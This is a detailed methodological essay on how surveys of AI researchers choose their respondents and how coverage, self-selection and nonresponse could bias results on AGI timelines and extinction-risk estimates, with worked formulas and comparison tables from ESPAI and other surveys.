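AI experts have no official roll like the one pollsters can use to find out which voters a mailing list leaves out. Each team that surveys AI experts therefore writes its own list, and in doing so decides what "expert" means in its results.

Early organisers surveyed groups they could reach. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. When ESPAI began in 2016, its organisers invited researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. For *What are AI researchers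 worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited a broader group, people who had posted AI papers to the open repository arXiv.

Other teams have found respondents through a learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), or, like Pew, through conference programmes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) chose its experts for their standing in several fields. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the effort to prevent human extinction, surveyed the people due to attend.

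| Survey | When asked | Frame | Invited | Analysed | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four groups of conference-goers, society members and top authors | 549 | 170 | Everyone in the groups |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 1,634 | 352 | All authors the team could contact |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | about 4,300 | 738 | Random half of the authors |
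| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 20,066 | 2,778 | All authors with an email address |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 99,516 | 4,260 | Random draw from 165,226 authors |
| AAAI panel | reported 2025 | Members of the association | – | 475 | Members who answered |
| Pew | 2024 | Authors and presenters at 21 conferences, living in the United States | – | 1,013 | List compiled from conference programmes |
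| LEAP | from June 2025 | No list | – | 339 experts | Picked by the organisers |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Guests at one summit | – | 59 | Guests who let the organisers publish their answers |

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how the mix of groups can decide the result. Across all respondents, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was also 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. If the AGI conferences had been smaller, or their attendees less eager to reply, the combined median would probably have been several years later even if everyone's opinions had been the same.

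### Lists made from publications

An advantage of ESPAI's rule is that anyone can check it. For the 2023 edition, the organisers collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. So even within the frame, about 15% of authors never received an invitation.

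The 2022 edition had drawn only on authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and had contacted only half of them because the organisers were sharing the addresses with another survey team. Grace and colleagues found that expanding from two venues to six in 2023 hardly changed the results. The 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. This is reassuring about the choice between leading venues, but it is not evidence about people who publish at none of them.

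O'Donovan and colleagues extracted the name of every author from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four of arXiv's computer science categories, covering AI in general, machine learning, computer vision and language. Their list is broader than ESPAI's because it covers four years instead of one, includes papers that no conference has accepted, and includes people from other disciplines, such as scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, another 20% said "somewhat", about 5% said "slightly", and 32 people said "not at all".

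The team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it, but 77% of the arXiv respondents still worked in universities or research organisations. An earlier survey by Bao and colleagues drew its sample from Web of Science, an index of academic journals and proceedings, and wrote only to each paper's corresponding author.

O'Donovan and colleagues drew their invitees at random, but they describe their approach as "purposive" and "convenience" sampling. Both terms are fair, because the random draw makes the invitees resemble the list, but the list was the easiest one to build. AI Impacts has complained that this survey's population was "selected by the authors and not transparent". The complaint about selection applies to every survey in the table, since somebody also selected ESPAI's six venues. Calling the population "not transparent" seems harsh, given that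 the published paper gives the categories, the dates and the number of authors.

The AAAI survey used a different kind of frame, a society's membership. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the 475 AAAI respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. ESPAI's 2023 frame included authors at AAAI's conference, and respondents from its newly added venues held much the same opinions as the rest. AAAI's many researchers who work on logic, search and planning and not on large neural networks may therefore not be why the society's respondents doubted scaling. Pew's list includes presenters as well as authors, so it can reach people who speak about AI without writing papers, but only if they live in the United States.

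### Who is missing

Coverage error depends on how many people a frame leaves out and how much they differ from those it includes. Let W be the share of the target population that is missing from the frame. The population's average is then a weighted average of the two parts:

> population average = (1 − W) × frame average + W × average of those missing

Subtracting this from the frame average gives

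> coverage error = W × (frame average − average of those missing)

Suppose that a quarter of all AI experts work in companies and never publish, and that 60% of them hold some view that only 40% of published authors hold. The error is 0.25 × (40 − 60), or −5 points, so a perfect survey of published authors would report 40% when the true figure for all experts is 45%. That error is modest, but it is more than twice the 1.9-point margin of error for a random sample of 2,778. Nobody can work out the error for a real survey of AI experts, because researchers would first have to agree on who counts as an expert to know W, the share of experts the survey leaves out.

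The surveys' most serious omission is probably staff at AI companies. Some of them publish at the big conferences and so appear in ESPAI's sampling frame, but many who build the most capable systems do not. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that AI research was "becoming rapidly privatised" when they ran their survey. If so, a list of published authors covers a smaller share of the field each year.

It is less clear which way their absence biases the results. Some heads of AI companies have predicted very fast progress. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. But company heads have products to sell and investors to impress, and their views may not represent those of their employees. LEAP includes 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Its organisers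 compared the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists in pairs on each question. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

That is some evidence against the popular idea that company staff are the optimists and economists the sceptics, but it is not strong because the groups are small. With two groups of 76 people and a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a gap has to reach about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. Staff at the leading companies could also differ from the rest of the industry group in ways that can't be seen in this comparison.

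Researchers who publish only in languages other than English, such as Chinese or Japanese, are missing too. The venues ESPAI samples from publish in English. O'Donovan and colleagues note that their questionnaire was available only in English and that everyone on their list had published in English. Of the respondents who named a country, 11% worked in the United Kingdom and 8% in China, which surely doesn't reflect the relative size of AI research in the two countries.

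ESPAI's results hint at how much this might matter. Its main question about timing is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. They made up 624 of the 1,609 people in that comparison, or 39%. Suppose their true share among the world's AI researchers is 60%, and the ones the survey missed think like those who replied. If the overall forecast is treated as a simple average, correcting the share would move the date earlier by 0.21 × 11 years, or a little over two years. So this gap in coverage probably can't explain why one survey's date is decades later than another's.

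Finally, people who study catastrophic risk or specialise in forecasting rarely publish at machine-learning conferences, so ESPAI and any other survey that samples technical authors will reach few of them.

### Who is included without having studied the question

A list of authors also includes many people who know a great deal about AI but have hardly considered the survey's questions. Someone may have worked on medical images for ten years without needing to think about when machines could do every job. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked participants how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI, and only 7.6% chose "a great deal". For the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the figure was 10.3%. The option below "a great deal" was "a lot", which required only having "thought enough to have my own views on the topic".

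That is no fault if the respondents serve as a sample of their field, because casual opinions are what much of the field has. It matters more if they serve as judges of the technology, since a judge of extinction risk should perhaps have spent longer than a quarter of an hour on it. (The median participant took an estimated 16 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire.)

Leaving out the casual respondents would change the answers about risk somewhat. Grace and colleagues report that participants who had thought more about the dangers of AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. But among those who had given AI's social impacts little or very little thought, AI Impacts found that the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

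### The same question to different people

Two surveys may disagree because they had different respondents, used different questions or took place at different times. The clearest evidence about the effect of the choice of respondents comes from cases where one team asked several groups the same question at the same time.

In all three published editions of ESPAI, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with first degrees from North America. In 2016, the Asian group expected it in 30 years and the North American group in 74. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Where someone took a first degree may be a proxy for differences in culture, in age, in the kind of AI research people do, or in how they read an English question.

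Karger and colleagues' 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared forecasts by people with different kinds of expertise. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. After months of forecasting and discussion, the groups' median probabilities of AI causing human extinction by 2100 were still far apart, at 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general existential-risk experts. The specialist groups were too small to rank against one another, but their difference from the superforecasters is harder to dismiss, and a lack of exposure to the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain it.

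A single figure for all the tournament's participants would therefore mean very little. In Grace and colleagues' comparison, 88 of the 162 participants were superforecasters, so an overall median would fall close to the superforecasters' range. With twice as many risk specialists and half as many superforecasters, the median would have been much higher.

Some group differences are smaller. LEAP's superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from its experts on 69% of forecasts, though where the two groups differed, the superforecasters nearly always expected less progress. LEAP's questions are mostly about nearer and more ordinary matters, such as electricity use and driverless taxis. People who agree about those may still disagree about extinction, because they have less evidence about it.

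Differences between survey results may have little to do with differences between the groups sampled. In 2019 another team surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, received 524 replies from 2,652 invitations, and asked how likely the long-run effect of HLMI was to be extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 2%. ESPAI asked authors at the same two conferences in 2016 and again in 2022, and the median was 5% both times. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 2% to 5% when only a modest share of respondents answer differently.

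When a sample splits into two camps, the choice of respondents can change which camp has the majority. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, 54% of respondents expected the ability to develop frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other actors by 2035, and 46% expected it to stay with a few. Hardly anyone took a position in between. With 350 respondents, replacing 14 people from the larger camp with 14 from the smaller one would produce a tie.

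### People who join a group because of their views

The 59 guests at the 2026 summit gave by far the most alarming answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest equalled ESPAI's median. The guests' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

The summit's results differ from ESPAI's partly because the questions differed. The summit's question about catastrophe covered every cause, including nuclear war, whereas ESPAI's asked about AI. The summit defined AGI as machines able to take over more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. ESPAI's question about full automation of labour (FAOL) required every occupation to be automatable, and its respondents gave an even chance of that by 2116. ESPAI's respondents also answered more than two years before the summit's.

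But the guests' answers would probably differ from other researchers' on any question about risk, because people seldom devote their careers to preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. Imagine 10,000 researchers, of whom 6,000 put the risk at 1%, 3,000 at 10% and 1,000 at 50%. The median is 1%. Now suppose that one in 1,000 of the first group goes to work on AI safety, one in 100 of the second, and one in 20 of the third. The safety field then has 6 + 30 + 50 = 86 members, and their median is 50%. Nobody changed their estimate after joining, so the difference between the medians comes entirely from the correlation between being in the field and the answer given, as in Meng's formula.

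Surveying guests at a summit adds a second round of selection, because the organisers choose whom to invite. Critics of the survey complained that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle, and that some had read memos arguing for particular priorities before they answered. An organiser replied that the effect was real but smaller than the critics thought, because many guests had formed their views long before. According to the survey's write-up, the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated attention.

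The guests may still be right. People who study a danger for years may rate it higher because they understand it better. But selection could produce the same survey results, so the gap between 5% and 25% can't be read as the effect of expertise.

The same reasoning applies to the authors in ESPAI's frame, although commentators mention it less often. People who think that AI will do great harm, or that it will never amount to much, have a reason not to work on it. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of researchers said that AI's risks were greater than its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, whereas 36% of the public did. Researchers may be more hopeful because they know the technology better, or they may have become researchers because they were hopeful. So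 a broad sample of AI researchers isn't a neutral baseline for measuring the bias of safety specialists, because both groups chose their work partly for reasons connected with the question.

### A broad frame or a chosen panel

The best argument for a broad frame is that the organisers can't steer the result by choosing whom to ask. AI Impacts says it writes to every author it can contact at its chosen venues to avoid relying on less transparent judgements of expertise. Another team could apply the same rule next year and get a comparable list. A broad frame also defines a real, if odd, population, such as authors at six venues in 2022, and a survey can be more or less accurate about that population.

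Such a survey can also refute claims about a field. AI Impacts observes that people have often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. A critic could dismiss a few worried professors as exceptions, but would find it much harder to dismiss the answers of thousands of authors recruited by a fixed rule, even if those authors are poor forecasters.

Results from a chosen panel can't be generalised in this way to a wider population of experts. LEAP's panel of 339 consists of 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. No population of experts has those proportions, so "the median expert" in LEAP's results means the median of that mixture. A panel with twice as many economists would have been equally defensible, and its medians might have been different.

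In return, the organisers get more effort from respondents and a wider range of expertise. LEAP's members answer new questions every month and explain their reasoning, writing 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds. ESPAI's 16 minutes are too short for that. A panel can also include people who know things that machine-learning researchers don't. How fast companies adopt AI is at least as much a question for economists as for computer scientists, and how governments will react falls outside both fields.

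In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 risks, far more than a short questionnaire could treat with care. They judged that 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe, a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion, fall far short of extinction. A policymaker can use these results as the considered view of 272 informed people, but it would be a mistake to report them as the view of AI experts in general, because people who agree to spend several rounds ranking the dangers of AI are more likely than most to think the dangers deserve that effort.

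The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) examined what national security practitioners, as distinct from researchers or the public, believe about AI. Most of its respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. This is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because few of the respondents build AI. But officials act on their beliefs, whether or not they are right, so they are the target population for a study of how governments may behave.

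For a claim about what AI researchers think, a broad sampling frame with a published selection rule is clearly better, and ESPAI and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues come closest to this. A panel's members give advice but don't represent their profession, so journalists mislead readers when they attribute a panel's figure to the whole profession.

### A sample belongs to a date

A sampling frame determines who was asked and when. The timing matters more for surveys about AI than for most surveys, because opinions about AI have changed faster than opinions on most subjects do. ESPAI has kept most of its questions the same, which makes its three published editions directly comparable.

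| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year in the six years to 2022, and by 13 years in the next 14 months. During those 14 months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and thousands of people signed two widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI. Adding four venues does not explain the shift, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else in 2023. Chance doesn't explain it either. Grace and colleagues tested the change among participants who received one of the question's two formats, and found that the probability of so large a difference arising by chance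 was about one in 10,000.

Researchers brought their dates for HLMI forward, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Someone who knew only about the change in dates would probably have guessed that researchers had become more frightened. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both later editions.

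The published figures are now old. AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, and in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", but the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest with published results. Its participants answered three years ago. The paper by O'Donovan and colleagues is dated March 2026, but its respondents answered in the summer of 2024. Other evidence suggests that expectations have moved further since then. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users are not AI researchers, and the site defines general AI differently from ESPAI, but a shift of eight years in only two years makes it hard to believe that researchers would still say 2047.

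None of the newer surveys repeats an older one. A survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026 found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may have changed in three years, but the percentages can't show how many researchers changed their minds, because the surveys questioned different people and one asked about support for a slowdown while the other asked about optimism.

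Even ESPAI's repeated questions can't quite show whether researchers have changed their minds. Its organisers draw up a new list of authors each time, and AI research has grown so quickly that many people on the 2023 list would not have been on the 2016 one. The average answer can therefore change because researchers change their minds or because new researchers hold different views. LEAP plans to put many of its questions to the same people again, which would separate these two causes. But a panel recruited in 2025 will become less representative of the field as new researchers enter it.

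## Do the researchers who reply differ from those who do not?

People invited to take a survey choose whether to answer, and most AI researchers don't. The ESPAI team wrote to 20,066 authors in October 2023 and heard back from 2,778. Critics suspect that those who didn't reply worry less about AI than those who did, which would make the well-known 5% figure too high. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. Nobody knows what they would have said, but it is possible to rule out some kinds of bias and to calculate how far the other kinds could shift the results.

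### Which response rate?

AI Impacts compares ESPAI's response rate of 15% with 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, but the two rates are calculated differently. ESPAI's organisers left out addresses that did not work, and AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. The 4% is the share of everyone on the other survey's mailing list whose answers went into the final analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They cite RR6, one of AAPOR's standard formulas, which includes partial as well as complete questionnaires.

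The percentages below are shares of all the addresses each team wrote to.

| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (13.8%) | – |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Finished and ticked the consent box | – | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Among people with working addresses, 17.7% opened ESPAI and 15% answered at least one question. The share of people who finished ESPAI was about two and a half times the share who finished the other survey, rather than nearly four times.

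When Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter called lilly argued that the 15% response rate was too low to rule out serious bias, pointing out that leading medical journals ask for 60% or more. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys from 2003, in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This makes ESPAI's rate respectable for a survey of its size, but doesn't show that its answers are accurate, because typical surveys may be biased too.

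Organisers also have only limited control over the response rate. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) invited authors from the same six venues as ESPAI, seven months later, and offered the same $50. Only 6.2% answered even the first question. Reminders, survey fatigue or the subject could explain the gap. ESPAI's invitation mentioned the future of AI progress, whereas the other invitation said only that the survey was related to AI. If the mention of AI's future attracted the extra respondents, ESPAI may have got a higher response rate but a sample more interested in the topic.

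AI Impacts has published results from the 2024 edition of ESPAI as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey had 43% fewer respondents than in 2023. In its FAQ, AI Impacts mentions "tens of thousands" of people in connection with a question it asked those who did not take part. If AI Impacts invited at least 20,000 people, the response rate was below 8%.

The earlier formula for coverage error also works for nonresponse, and it shows why the rate alone says so little about bias:

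> nonresponse bias = share who did not reply × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

For ESPAI the first factor is 0.85. If 40% of both respondents and nonrespondents hold some view, the bias is zero. If 40% of respondents but only 20% of nonrespondents hold it, the bias is 17 points. A survey with a 60% response rate would have a bias of 16 points if the two groups differed by 40 points. The *Literary Digest* got back 24% of its cards in 1936, a higher response rate than ESPAI's 15%.

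The survey methodologists Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva tested the connection in 2008, using 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias directly. They found that a survey's response rate was a poor guide to its bias, and that the bias varied widely between questions in the same survey. The formula predicts this, because every question in a questionnaire has roughly the same response rate, but respondents and nonrespondents may differ on one subject and agree on another. ESPAI could therefore represent researchers' views accurately on when AI will fold laundry but not on human extinction, or the reverse.

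### Why people did not take part

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited to take a survey in 2023 and did not respond. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that respondents are more likely to be junior, because such surveys attract people who have less email or are keen to be heard.

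Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and then declined to take part. He thought many of them reflected the perspective of people who expect AI to be an existential threat, and he objected to being told to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also disliked the questions about extinction, but he had taken part and later regretted it.

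Mitchell's reason for not replying would bias the results only if busy people hold different opinions from people with time to spare. Dietterich's is more troubling because it was an opinion about the subject of the survey. If many others declined for the same reason, the sample has too few people who reject the way of thinking behind the extinction questions. On the forum, lilly suggested a milder version, in which researchers who are not worried about AI don't bother to open the survey. The evidence for this was mostly conversations with two computer science professors, and Grace reasonably asked why such impressions should be less biased than her survey.

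AI Impacts says that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and that a few of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation.

Other evidence suggests that surveys about AI may attract people who like it. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked members of the public whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans with AI. Those who said they probably would had a more favourable attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (an average of 3.63 against 3.13 on the study's scale), and were more often men. This is only indirect evidence about who answers a questionnaire for researchers, because joining such a panel means working alongside AI, and because people do not always do what they say they will. But it is a reason not to assume that the researchers who reply are more alarmed about AI than those who do not.

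### What the checks rule out

AI Impacts' main precaution was to keep the invitation vague. It described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most recipients could not use their views about extinction to decide whether to reply. The invitation did link to earlier editions and name some of the organisers, whom a few recipients would recognise. In 2022 Grace tried sending it with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Each combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace was changing other things at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment, but if the institute's name had strongly attracted or repelled recipients, the response rates would probably have differed more.

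The vague wording protects the questions about risk from self-selection better than those about timing, because someone with strong views on how fast AI will advance would see at once that a survey on "the future of AI progress" was relevant to them.

The organisers also paid each participant $50 and sent at least four reminders. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended the survey on the forum, argued that if people reply for the money, their opinions have less influence on whether they take part. However, as he acknowledged, $50 may mean more to a student than to an engineer at a technology company, so payment can reduce one bias while adding to another.

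Once people had started, nearly all of them carried on. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts works through a pessimistic case in which the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were exactly the least worried ones. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. This practically excludes the possibility that unworried researchers distorted the results by quitting halfway. (The 2022 edition is less well protected, as only 73% of its respondents finished.)

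People who left before answering anything are harder to dismiss. In 2023, 492 people opened the questionnaire, looked at up to three pages and went away. AI Impacts considers the possible bias small, because only the third page mentioned extinction and many of them had probably left before reaching it. That is plausible, but the number is large enough to matter in the worst case. Among respondents, 57.8% gave a probability of at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, the figure for everyone who opened the survey would be

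> 0.578 × 2,778 / 3,270 ≈ 49%

and their median would fall just below 5%.

Removing the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in AI's social impacts would not bring the median probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5%. Even if that includes everyone with a particular interest, (57.8 − 10.3)/(100 − 10.3), or 53%, of the others gave at least 5% too. The median was also 5% among people who had given the matter little thought. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of passion for the subject, so this is good evidence that AI safety campaigners did not produce the 5% median.

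But removing enthusiasts doesn't make up for the absence of people like Dietterich. In 2024 AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link to explain why they had not taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts took this to suggest that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents had reasons connected with their opinions, though it thought even that unlikely.

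If 10% of nonrespondents refused on principle, all of them would give an extremely bad outcome less than 5%, and the other nonrespondents think like the respondents, then the share giving at least 5% would be 57.8% × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.9), or 53%, and the median would not change. With two refusers in 12, or 17%, the share would be just under 50%. Twelve volunteers are too few to show which figure is closer, and people who refuse a survey on principle may also refuse to explain why.

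AI Impacts mostly considers the possible distortions one at a time and finds each too small to matter, but they could act together. If we remove all the enthusiasts and also assume that 10% of nonrespondents are refusers, the share falls to about 48%. That is enough to move the median, though both assumptions are extreme.

### Comparing the people instead of their opinions

AI Impacts compared the backgrounds of respondents and nonrespondents, though it could not find out what nonrespondents thought. It took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and used public information to estimate each person's gender, region, employer, citation count and the year they started a doctorate. According to Grace and colleagues, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations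 were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

So Mitchell was right that eminent researchers reply less often. This matters only if their answers differ from other people's, and on risk they hardly do. Of the respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all participants. Suppose these researchers are 30% of those invited. At 69% of the average response rate, they would be about 21% of respondents, and weighting their answers to count for 30% would raise the overall figure by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

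Experience is slightly more strongly related to the answers. Among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, 48.0% gave a probability of 5% or more. If this group made up 10% of respondents but 20% of those invited, correcting for the difference would lower the overall figure by about one point.

The shortage of industry staff is less worrying because the median answer on extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, and they were only about a tenth of the people invited. The shortfall in replies from Asia made the results less alarming. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, and they expected HLMI sooner. If the Asian group replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share in the HLMI comparison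 is about 46% rather than 39%, and correcting for this would bring the average forecast forward by a little under a year.

These comparisons make it unlikely that an imbalance in gender, region, seniority or employer has seriously distorted the results. They can't rule out that researchers who replied hold different opinions from those of the same gender, region, seniority and employer who didn't. Likewise, when the association asked its members about moving its conference online, the ages of those who replied matched the membership's exactly, but the result was still off by 25 points.

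*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a more thorough version of the check. The survey's organisers knew the field, publications, citations, academic age and previous involvement with AI of everyone they had contacted. They estimated how likely each kind of researcher was to reply, separately for each field, and gave more weight to respondents of the kinds that seldom did. They also capped the largest weights so that a few unusual people could not dominate the results. ESPAI's organisers could do something similar if they had such data for all 20,066 invitees. Previous involvement with AI would be little use because everyone on their list has published AI research, but they could use something closer to the survey's subject, such as whether a person had written about AI safety or signed one of the open letters about AI's dangers. Weighting on a public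 stance would correct for some of the selection by opinion that weighting on citations misses.

### How much could the missing answers matter?

Suppose that 15% of the researchers invited to a survey reply, and that 40% of those who reply are concerned about AI, meaning they give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. (In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% did.) The concerned respondents are then 0.15 × 40%, or 6%, of everyone invited. The true share of concerned researchers among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those who didn't reply are concerned, to 91%, if all of them are.

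The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people who did not reply, here 85 percentage points. It would be the same if ESPAI had contacted two million people and received 300,000 replies. Even a survey that met the medical journals' 60% standard would have bounds of 24% and 64%, so meeting that standard does not prove that a result is sound. But nobody believes that all the nonrespondents are unconcerned, or that all of them are concerned. The bounds show how little the replies establish without assumptions about the people who did not reply.

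To get further, one has to assume something about how differently the two sides behave. Let s be the concerned share of respondents and k the number of times as often that concerned people reply. Then

> true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s at 40% and an overall response rate of 15%, the results are as follows.

| Who replies more | Response rate, concerned | Response rate, others | True share concerned |
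|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned people, 3 times as often | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| Concerned people, twice as often | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| Concerned people, 1.5 times as often | 19.5% | 13% | 31% |
| Neither | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Others, 1.5 times as often | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| Others, twice as often | 10.5% | 21% | 57% |

Christiano thought a ratio of three was implausible and would have been surprised even by two. The biggest differences he could see in response rates between groups of researchers, such as academics and industry staff, were about 1.5 to one, and he expected opinions to have an effect of about that size. He also argued that if opinions about risk could double the response rate to a vaguely described survey, many other attitudes should have similarly large effects, and they can't all do so at once. He thought a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

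The *Literary Digest* poll offers a rough comparison. By Lusinchi's estimates, Landon's supporters returned their cards about 1.7 times as often as Roosevelt's. They knew they were being asked about the election, whereas most people invited to take ESPAI did not know they would be asked about extinction, so the ratio for ESPAI is probably lower. But I'm wary of treating 1.5 as an upper limit, because it comes from differences in jobs and seniority, and nobody has measured how much opinions affect response rates.

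Much smaller ratios can still distort an estimate. If researchers were evenly split on a question, and 16.8% of one side and 13.2% of the other replied, the overall response rate would be 15%, and the first side would make up 16.8/(16.8 + 13.2), or 56%, of the replies. Hardly anyone would notice this 3.6-point difference in response rates, which corresponds to a data defect correlation of only 0.05. Yet the estimate of the first side's share would be six points too high. An error of that size is typical of a random sample of about 70 people, whereas a random sample of 2,778 would typically be off by one point.

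Narrow majorities are therefore the least reliable results. If the majority for slowing or stopping frontier development that Sandle reported were 55%, supporters would have needed to reply only 1.22 times as often as everyone else to produce it from an even split. Lopsided results are much more reliable. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. If most researchers really held this view, everyone else would have to have replied ten times as often as those who held it, which is hard to believe even with the survey's low response rate.

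### Is the median any safer?

When concerned people are over-represented, the percentage of respondents who are concerned rises, even if only slightly, but the median may not change, because many people give the same round number. In the 2023 ESPAI, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore answered at least 5% but less than 10%, so the median could stay the same even if a different respondent were in the middle.

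The true median is below 5% only if fewer than half of all invitees would give 5% or more, which requires people who would give at least 5% to reply more than 1.37 times (0.578/0.422) as often as people who would give less. The median reaches 10% only if people who would give less than 10% reply at least 1.63 times (0.62/0.38) as often as the rest. Between those two ratios, the median stays at 5% or a little above, but the share of concerned researchers could be wrong by ten points.

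That is more robust than a percentage, but 1.37 is not a large ratio. It corresponds to response rates of 17.3% and 12.7%, and is smaller than the 1.5 that Christiano considered realistic. If the ratio were above 1.37, the median could fall quite suddenly to the next popular answer, perhaps 1% or 2%, and journalists would report that researchers had become much less worried.

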